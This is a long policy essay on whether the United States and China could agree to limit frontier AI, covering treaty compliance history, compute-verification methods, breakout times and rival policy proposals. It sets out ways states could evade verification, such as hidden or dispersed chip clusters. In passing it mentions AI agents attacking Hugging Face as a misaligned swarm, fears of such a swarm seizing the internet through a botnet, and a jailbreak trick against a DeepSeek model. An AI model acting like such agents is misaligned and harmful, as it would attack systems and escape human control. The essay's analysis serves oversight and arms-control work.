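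Senate approval only partly protects a treaty from American withdrawal. The constitution doesn't say how the country leaves a treaty, and modern presidents have generally done it without Congress. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan in order to recognise Beijing, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but President George W. Bush left it to build missile defences. The Senate had also approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, by 93 to 5, but Trump left it after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

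A Senate-approved treaty is still harder to abandon, because many politicians in both parties have voted for it and any law implementing it stays in force until Congress repeals it. Congress can also try to stop a president from withdrawing. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. It could do the same for an AI agreement, though it is uncertain whether courts would uphold such a law.

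Trump also complained that China, which was not a party to the missile treaty, could build the weapons it banned. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could become fragile for the same reason if a third country approached the frontier of AI development.

The United States announced all four withdrawals, and both missile treaties required six months' notice. But six months' notice would help China little if it had neglected its own chip industry.

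### What the record can and can't support

China's position relative to other countries explains some of its choices about which agreements to join. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let it keep its nuclear weapons, but refused to discuss a cap on its arsenal while that arsenal was much smaller than the American one. What China would have to give up explains at least as much. It signed the nuclear test ban once it had finished testing, and joined the ban on chemical weapons while declaring that it had no stockpile. The United States likewise left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it had come to want the missile defenses the treaty prohibited. A limit on frontier AI would require both governments to give up something they want now, and no agreement China has joined has required that of it on a comparable scale.

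China accepts inspections of its chemical plants, where inspectors threaten few military secrets, but won't let outsiders count its nuclear forces. Whether it would accept inspections of data centres therefore depends largely on whether its leaders come to see them as industrial or military sites.

Compliance is most clearly linked to outside detection. After foreigners exposed China's conduct in the magnet, hacking and CFC-11 cases, Beijing made a promise or tightened enforcement. It also faced possible sanctions over the magnets and the hacking, but the decline in hacking didn't last. These cases support an agreement that combines independent monitoring with consequences much more than one that relies on either government's own reports.

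A percentage calculated from these cases would be misleading. China joined seven of the ten agreements in the opening table, and it broke two of them if only the sea ruling and the hacking count as breaches, or four if the magnets and CFC-11 count too. The United States joined eight and left four, but the table includes those four because they are famous. Both countries also keep many agreements on aviation, post and shipping that get little attention, and including those would make each look far more reliable.

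The count also leaves out undiscovered cheating. The Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The ban had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

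## Could each side check that the other was complying?

A government would not need to trust its rival much if it could catch cheating in time to respond. It would have to notice the breach, confirm it and act before the rival finished the forbidden model, so whether it has time depends on how long that model takes to build (the breakout time). Slow detection also makes cheating more tempting, as in the repeated game.

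Of all the kinds of agreement, verified limits on training or compute depend most on whether each side can check the other's compliance. Common testing standards also require checks, because someone has to confirm that the model a company runs is the one it tested.

Either side can cheat by doing forbidden work on chips the other side knows about or by using hidden chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider hidden chips the harder problem. Inspectors can switch off a chip as a last resort, but only if they have found it.

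### The methods, from chip factories to spies

The table relies mainly on the two fullest surveys of the methods, one by Baker and colleagues and the other by Scher and Thiergart, who wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for MIRI. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods still need years of research.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
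|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | New chips that go missing | Who owns chips, and where | Feasible within a year for new chips |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Location and size | In use |
| Inspectors and cameras | False chip counts, removal, tampering | Whatever visitors can see | Feasible now, if governments allow it |
| Security features inside chips | Forbidden work, moved chips | Potentially everything, if the security fails | Two to five years for new chips |
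| Devices attached near chips | Undeclared work on known chips | Data traffic or power use | Prototypes; one to three years to develop and fit |
| Repeating declared work | False accounts of what chips did | Code and data, inside a sealed room | Early pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Answers to agreed questions | Ready, but of uncertain value |
| National intelligence | Potentially any breach | Whatever spies find | In use |

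Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, follow it to a registered data centre and check later that a random sample was still there. The Chinese plants that make Huawei's chips would have to admit inspectors too. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because more than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to uses other than AI. Some data centres also run classified government networks that AI inspectors don't need to see. A register would reveal where each country keeps its chips, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar disclosure when they told each other where their nuclear weapons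 bases were.

Satellites can pick out a large AI data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records are harder to interpret, because smelters and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power.

At declared sites, inspectors could count chips and install cameras to show that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that this access can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet, though it puts secrets at risk. Under nuclear treaties, host-country officials limit that risk by accompanying inspectors the whole time. Escorts offer less protection when an inspector needs to know what a chip is computing, since finding out may require examining a company's most valuable code.

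Technical devices could replace some of these visits. A chip could show roughly where it was by answering signed messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer for it. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware several times. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

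Equipment outside the chip avoids part of this problem. The two countries could design it together, take samples apart to look for hidden functions, and fit it to existing chips. One such device, a network tap, copies data as it passes along a cable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's upfront price. The links between chips inside the data centre carry far more data, so tapping would probably have to start with a few of them and expand.

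Scher and Thiergart also like a cruder device that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data and would not require inspectors to see any code. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could still run a model to answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in training one.

### Repeating the work

Suppose a company says that its chips spent a month answering customers' questions. A design in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would test that claim in roughly this way:

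1. Taps copy the data that moves through the site and compute a short digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint doesn't show the contents, but the company can't change its records later without producing a mismatch.
2. Inspectors choose a few moments at random.
3. The company loads the model, code and inputs for those moments into a computer cluster with no connection to the outside.
4. The cluster repeats the work and compares the results with the recorded traffic.
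5. Only the verdict leaves the room.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the host country control everything that leaves such a room while the inspecting country secures the computers in it. Inspectors would then add up the hours of chip time the declared work needed and compare the total with power readings. If the chips had used much more power than that work required, they had probably also been used for undeclared work.

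This method can't detect every violation. Power readings are imprecise, so a small share of a data centre's work could go undetected. Researchers also don't yet have a complete set of tests for detecting records that a company has invented to pass the check.

### People who know

Frontier models have taken many people to build. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini model, and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3. Under an agreement, these employees could meet inspectors regularly in private and be rewarded for reporting a breach. Baker and colleagues propose restricting the questions to a narrow, agreed list to protect trade secrets. Interviews would work much better in California than in China, and they will become less effective everywhere as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people know what a laboratory is doing.

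Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But publishing evidence may reveal how a government got it, and other countries can't easily check a claim that comes without evidence.

### What engineers have built

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects under way in the summer of 2026. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot system that taps a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats the chips' work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both its failures and its successes. Both companies sell or develop these tools, so they have an incentive to be optimistic about them.

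Their own progress reports are less optimistic. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* grades several parts of the recomputation method as not on track, including the security of the servers that would repeat the work. Attempts to break the method have not begun. Lucid hopes to have a complete system in a working data centre, with a competent team paid to attack it, within 18 months. In the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of one component, Amodo rated only four of 17 engineering tasks as active.

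Some of this work would also help with testing standards. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's answers so that outsiders can tell which model produced them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. An inspector could then confirm that the model a company released was the one it had tested.

An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on chip counts, inspectors and spies, and add devices later. Governments could start working on the devices before they agreed on any limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test their equipment, and Amodo cites that experiment as a model. A similar trial with network taps would not commit Washington or Beijing to slowing down.

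### Could 10,000 chips stay hidden?

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, though a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. A cluster of 10,000 would then perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. The cluster would draw roughly 14 megawatts, though estimates run from 10 to 15 depending on how much supporting equipment they include.

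Satellites would probably find a cluster if its owner didn't try to hide it. If the owner did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. They warn that their 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study that used public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a rich state could train a large model on the seabed if it accepted heavy costs and delays, but that it would more likely build underground or disguise a building on land. An underwater site is easiest to notice during construction, because the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships and most of them are traceable.

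Repairs are a problem for any hidden site. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 cluster, which had 16,384 H100s and 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have nearly five interruptions a day. Technicians would have to come and go, and any of them might reveal the site.

A side that cheated would also need chips that the other side had not counted, and China may have plenty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and 66 times the amount needed in the example. Most of these chips are presumably used for ordinary commercial work, but no American official could say where they all are.

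The problem extends beyond China. Researchers have used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A state would therefore have a fair chance of hiding 10,000 chips for some months. A limit on training has to be safe even if that happens.

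### How long would breakout take?

The danger of a hidden cluster depends on what its owner wants to build. Suppose the forbidden model needs 10²⁷ operations, about 30 times as many as the 90-day run above. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to train it at 40% utilization. It assumes that China has 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's middle estimate implies, and that the United States has 16 times as many.

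| Chips used | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 hidden chips | 8 years |
| 100,000 hidden chips | 10 months |
| One tenth of China's chips, used openly | 5 months |
| One tenth of America's chips, used openly | 9 days |

The real times would be longer, because a frontier developer also runs many experiments and trains the model further after the main run. Nobody has shown that 3 million chips can work efficiently on one model, either. Still, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would take so long to train this model that inspectors would have years to find it. A country that expelled the inspectors and used its declared chips would reveal its violation at once, but its rival might have little time to react. If an agreement leaves large stocks of working chips in place, both governments therefore need to prepare a response in advance.

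Resolving ambiguous evidence would take up part of that time. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government that suspects cheating first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer inspection or a temporary shutdown, and impose penalties only after that. Each step reduces the risk of a false accusation but gives a government that is cheating more time to finish.

Better algorithms shorten all the times in the table. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 hidden chips could wait two years for better methods before starting to train, and finish in just under three years in total instead of eight. A model as good as GPT-4 would now need about 100 H100s for ten weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 such chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling.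 No government would negotiate a treaty to prevent another GPT-4, but copying today's frontier models will also take less computation over time.

An agreement that restricted research might slow this trend. Without such restrictions, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

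### Small sites, research and military bases

Developers can divide a training run between distant data centres. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 chips spread over 20 sites, each drawing about 6 megawatts, and judge that a state could easily afford a 30% increase in cost. Satellites that reliably find only sites above 10 megawatts might miss all 20. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would address this by monitoring any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Many universities and small companies own that many chips, and inspectors could not keep visiting them all. A rule this strict would therefore need either reliable devices or a requirement to move chips into a few large centres.

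Limits on research are even harder to verify, because a person can work out a better training method on a small computer. The draft would forbid some research and use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban, but even an American company could keep a small team quiet. Each side could therefore trust a ban on research much less than a limit on large training runs, and successful hidden research would make the agreement less secure.

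Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military base, so Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military sites. If the armed forces insisted on having them there, the two countries could count the chips that went in and limit their number. A base with 1,000 H100s would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁷ operations with present methods, so the rival country could tolerate not knowing what the chips were used for. This works only if the register of chips is accurate, which makes undeclared chips a bigger problem than secrecy at any one base.

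### Who would be inspecting whom?

If inspectors go where the chips are, they will spend most of their time in the United States. At the present ratio, a rule that treated every chip alike would put about 16 American chips under inspection for each Chinese one. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical future that depends on this imbalance. In it, an American company develops AI that can do most remote work, China threatens war, and the two countries sign an agreement whose main purpose is to let China check that American development is moving slowly.

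That imbalance also affects how much each country could gain from a small breach. If checks on known chips missed 1% of each country's computing power, the missed American share would equal 16% of China's total. Chinese officials could therefore consider a margin of error dangerous even if American officials found it acceptable.

But the United States is easier to monitor than China. Even without inspections, building permits, company reports and journalists reveal a great deal about American data centres. Much less information is available about China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question as unanswered and tries to answer it in two ways, by counting chips and by estimating how much compute Chinese models need. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports an official Chinese figure of 1,882 exaflops,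 more than 6,000 times what a public list of supercomputers shows for China.

Outsiders know more about China's computing power than the figure of 6,000 suggests, because the list it comes from depends on voluntary entries and leaves out most commercial AI data centres. If the Chinese ministry counts operations at the precision used for training, its figure is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's estimate implies. Outsiders may know China's total fairly well but not where the chips are. American officials would therefore learn more from each visit to a Chinese site than Chinese officials would from a visit to an American one.

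Some of the chips that Chinese companies use are outside both China and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are more powerful than H100s, and that Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. The American rule of November 2026 may cut off many such arrangements. As long as they last, Japan, Malaysia and other host countries would also have to open their data centres to inspection, or Chinese developers could use the chips there to evade the agreement.

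These differences complicate the prediction that China would be the one to cheat. China's best opportunity to cheat is to leave smuggled chips off its declaration. It has a reason to do this even if it isn't planning to cheat, because declaring the chips would mean admitting to the smuggling. An agreement could remove that reason by promising not to punish anyone for chips declared at the start. America's best opportunity is to misuse a small part of a very large declared stock. An American company might do this without telling the government, and the United States would then be in breach even though its government hadn't decided to cheat.

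Roussel and colleagues found that being behind may give China more reason to cheat. But the United States has far more computing power to misuse, and it could advance faster if it left the agreement. Given the current gap in computing power, verification that satisfied both governments would require Chinese inspectors, or devices that Chinese engineers trust, in a large share of American AI data centres. A US administration that rejects "globalist regulation" might find this as hard to accept as Beijing would find American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

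## What agreements do the competing camps propose?

Americans who write about AI and China have proposed five broad approaches, only some of which involve an agreement. The approaches differ most in what they would require of the Chinese government.

| Approach | How it would work | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead, with no limits | Build faster than China and keep it short of chips | Nothing |
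| Extend the lead, then negotiate | Tighten controls, slow down by no more than the lead, seek a deal | Nothing at first; verified limits later |
| Cooperate narrowly | Exchange warnings, tests and guidelines; prepare verification | Regular talks between specialists |
| Halt, with verification | Ban large training runs and put chips under inspection | The same sacrifices as the United States |
| Deter without a treaty | Threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance | Belief in the threat, and care in making its own |

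### Stay ahead, with no limits

The Trump administration defended this approach throughout the autumn of 2026. It wants American companies to build quickly and sell their AI abroad, while China struggles to buy chips or copy American models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The article responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued fifty years ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's argument is a reason to be suspicious of the executives, but it doesn't help determine whether the danger is real.

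Racing requires no commitments from China, so Chinese cheating can't undermine it. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) defends Trump's belief that whoever wins AI wins.

But a country could win the AI race and then lose control of the AI it built. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accuses Amodei of forgetting this whenever he discusses China, and of assuming that AI will obey whichever government owns it. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who wrote that Chinese projects would run the same risks. The criticism applies better to Bessent and Trump, whose arguments for winning hardly mention loss of control.

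They could reply that if the United States stopped alone, the danger would remain because China would carry on. But the United States could adopt safety measures that slow its AI development without stopping it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and growing, which leaves room for some delay.

A lead also protects a country only for a while. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks developers may be cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of ten each year, compared with the factor of three that Scher and Thiergart cite. If so, many countries would be able to produce a capability within a few years that only the largest American data centres can produce today, regardless of who reached it first.

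### Extend the lead, then negotiate

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), released on 14 May while Trump was visiting Beijing, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China then gains the advantage by selling cheaper models abroad and using AI more widely at home.

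Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety. It thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead, both because a lead would provide leverage and because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip safety work. As evidence of weak Chinese safeguards, it cites a 2025 count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and an American government test of responses to plainly malicious requests. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, against 8% for American models. These figures don't show that the close race caused the weak safeguards.

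In September Amodei added a slowdown to this plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has started to speed up its own development, which he calls recursive self-improvement, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today, he says, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which could overlap:

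1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each frontier company with nearly the access of an employee. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever other companies do.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law prevents competitors from making such deals.
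3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Amodei's own series of steps for global agreement. The first is to ban certain dangerous uses. The next steps are tests for acute risks and a global standards body, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad slowdown much harder because the temptation to cheat could be enormous. Any deal would need either strong verification or terms so modest that cheating could not bring a decisive military advantage.

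Amodei models his speed limit on SALT, the Cold War talks on limiting missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument that measures how fast AI is improving itself. Embedded evaluators might judge this from inside a company, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace. But his example of an evaluator is METR, an American organisation, and Beijing would be unlikely to give METR's staff employee-like access to DeepSeek. A global version would need Chinese evaluators whom Americans trusted, or neutral evaluators whom both sides trusted.

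Amodei argues that democracies should slow AI development by no more than their lead over China. He wants to slow by a year or two, but most measurements put the lead at four to eight months. He therefore needs a larger lead, or for China to slow down too or sign an agreement. He expects tighter controls to widen the lead over three to five years, but the botnet he worries about could appear in less than a year.

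The present lead is long enough for short delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) discusses legislation and Anthropic's voluntary measures. In a summary quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he says the company has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Many critics object to Amodei's role more than to the steps he proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, follows a dispute in which Nathan Calvin confronted Amodei with a list of Anthropic's acts that fit badly with caution, including $500 billion in deals for computing power. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, among them delaying its Mythos model and not selling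 to Chinese-based companies. But a government could require embedded evaluators without trusting Amodei, and he has asked governments to do so. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime because passing laws takes time.

### Can the United States contain China and negotiate with it?

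The Lima statement and the incident channel show that China will sign modest agreements while export controls are in force. During the Cold War, pressure and cooperation coexisted on a larger scale. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, while those restrictions were in place.

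But SALT is weak evidence for Anthropic's view that a large lead brings the best talks, because the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles by 1972. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviets refused, objecting among other things that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. China's refusal to discuss nuclear limits while its arsenal is much smaller fits the same pattern.

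An article in The New Indian Express uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to argue against Amodei, who fears that a laggard would sprint while the leader pauses and would use export controls to hold it back. In the model, the article says, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more. The model also suggests that a wider lead could make a mutual pause harder to sustain, because a rival well behind has to fear a catastrophe more than twice as much as an evenly matched one before it will keep to the pause. A lead large enough to make a sprint hopeless should remove the temptation to try, but the United States would have to pass through the more dangerous intermediate range to get there.

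Bauschard worries about what China might do in the meantime. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. The language of containment may also make China less willing to negotiate. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci says he thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". He suggests that both sides start from what they stand to lose.

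Widening the US lead makes most sense as a way to slow down without China's consent, since a 24-month lead allows three times as much delay as an eight-month lead. It is much less promising as a way to win that consent, because China wants chips and the strategy depends on withholding them. To pursue both aims, the United States would have to say in advance which controls it would lift and what China would have to do first.

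### Cooperate narrowly

The Center for American Progress wants the US and Chinese governments to explore coordinating the pace of AI development. IFP has a more detailed plan for the first steps, with 23 recommendations that would not slow development yet.

IFP proposes a conditional rule for pacing. Experts would first decide which kinds of automated AI research become too dangerous, and at what level. If a company reached that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading the AI it already had. As an illustration of a possible trigger, IFP gives an AI system that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption.

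Recommendation 22 is that American officials use the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on automated AI research. The two sides would also discuss which verification technologies they might use and whether to audit each other or hire a third party. Recommendation 23 is that other countries with national AI institutes also develop common guidelines and verification techniques with China's institute, partly because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries.

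Misuse by terrorists and criminals is a natural subject for such talks, since an engineered pathogen would threaten both countries. China's open-weight models make the subject more urgent, because anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards. A shared test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would let each government see what the other's companies were about to release. China could take part without giving up any capability, though it would have to send specialists who were allowed to speak frankly.

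Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will find this approach too slow. Guidelines don't restrain anyone, and IFP concedes that each side may be tempted to claim it is managing the risks while doing nothing. Supporters of the approach can reply that verification devices take years to develop, so governments that start now would be better prepared to sign a stricter agreement after an alarming incident.

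IFP also wants to extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years in the best case, so Chinese negotiators would face the same mix of invitation and pressure as in Amodei's plan. Although IFP admits that foreign governments may distrust verification equipment that Washington helped to build, it prioritizes speed. Joint development would probably take longer, but China would be more likely to accept the equipment.

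### Halt, with verification

Scher and colleagues believe that racing towards superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement for MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the amount used to train GPT-4. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but could do smaller ones freely. People could keep using existing models. Owners would move their chips to registered sites, where inspectors would have continuous access until better devices were ready. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier to hide.

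The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could easily break the ceiling, reaching it in about three days. The 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored sites would need about five years. But a model trained just above the ceiling would probably be weaker than many already in use. To come anywhere near superintelligence, a cheat would have to go far beyond the limit or make large advances in secret research.

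Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by a council, with the United States and China as its first members. The two countries would draw in others by promising them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face controls on chips, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues think these pressures are necessary because a halt by the two powers alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. The full agreement would come in stages.

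China would have to open its data centres, restrict its researchers and help to police other countries. In return, it would get a leading role equal to America's and an end to American advances in AI. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead as a drawback of their plan. Chinese officials might think America would keep its lead, since American companies would keep their better existing models while the ceiling on training stopped Chinese companies from developing equivalents. Sharing access to those models would be one way to address this concern.

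Two governments would have to impose heavy costs on their own economies, and on everyone else's, because of a danger that many experts consider unlikely. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear power stations. The worked model of the race partly supports them. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, a country that trusts its rival has no reason to race once the risk reaches about 13%. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad, that threshold falls below 4%.

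That reasoning persuades only a government that believes the risk is real. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They also accept that a worldwide inspection system could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of that too.

### Deter without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rival states can restrain each other without signing an agreement. A state that saw a competitor about to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if they failed, bomb the data centres. Since each state knows this, the threat should deter all of them from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI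 Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the leading powers' situation. To make it more stable, they propose that governments say clearly what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening the American economy and armed forces.

China wouldn't have to promise anything under MAIM. It would have to know how far American projects had advanced, be able to damage them, and avoid attacking by mistake.

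Specialists at RAND, including Michael Mazarr, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to strike first, based on intelligence about how close a rival is to a breakthrough. That is hard to judge from outside, where a data centre training a new model can look like one running an existing model. Sabotage may also only delay a rival, and a company may keep copies of its model elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

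A defender of MAIM could answer that a threat of sabotage can deter even if it might fail, because few companies would spend $100 billion on a data centre that a rival might destroy. States will also be able to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. The Chinese move against Taiwan that FP Analytics imagined would follow the same logic, and it shows how such a policy could start a war.

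An agreed limit on training would make the threat of sabotage less dangerous, because each side would know what counted as a violation and could ask inspectors before acting. Sabotage is also easier to defend as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one. Scher and colleagues keep disruption in reserve for that role.

### What might bring China in?

**Chips** are the most obvious thing to offer. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge", and looser controls were among Xi's main requests before his September visit. But weak demand for the H200 suggests that older chips won't be enough, and that the Chinese government wants to stop depending on American ones. Washington could instead offer rented computing power in data centres outside China, where inspectors could work from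 the start and Washington could cut off a customer that cheated. Beijing would dislike this for those reasons, so the offer might have to include guarantees against a sudden cut-off.

**Shared benefits** worked in the ozone agreement, where China received more than any other country from the fund that paid for replacing CFCs. But the conditions attached to such an offer can make it unacceptable. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes a strategy in which democracies take the lead in AI and use its benefits to persuade autocracies not to attack them. AI would then defeat censorship, and Chinese people would bring about democratic reforms. China's security minister already fears AI-generated political argument, so the government would see this strategy as a plan to overthrow it. A share in new medicines, with no political aim attached, would be much easier to accept.

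**Equal status in writing the rules** would address the Global Times' complaint that Amodei wanted to shut China out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised China as one of five nuclear powers, which probably helped persuade it to join eventually. Equal status does less to ensure compliance. China helped negotiate the Law of the Sea Convention but still rejected the ruling made against China under it.

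**A serious accident** might change minds faster than any offer. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came before the hotline and the partial test ban of 1963. On a smaller scale, the attack on Hugging Face helped convince Amodei, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel two months after the attack became public. But Covid-19 killed millions of people, and the United States and China traded accusations about its origin. An AI accident is more likely to lead to cooperation if engineers can quickly establish its cause and both countries can see that it could have happened in their own laboratories.

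**American restraint first** has a mixed history. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises about a week later. When Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985, however, the United States kept testing. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, which helped produce a treaty, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it. These cases suggest starting with steps that would do little harm if China failed to respond. Washington could delay one class of training run for a few months, let Chinese specialists confirm the delay, and extend it only if China delayed its own runs.

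There is more historical support for offering China chips and money than for the other options, because China could lose them by cheating. The United States has not publicly offered either in exchange for limits on frontier AI, so nobody knows how much Beijing would ask for.

### Could a coalition begin without China?

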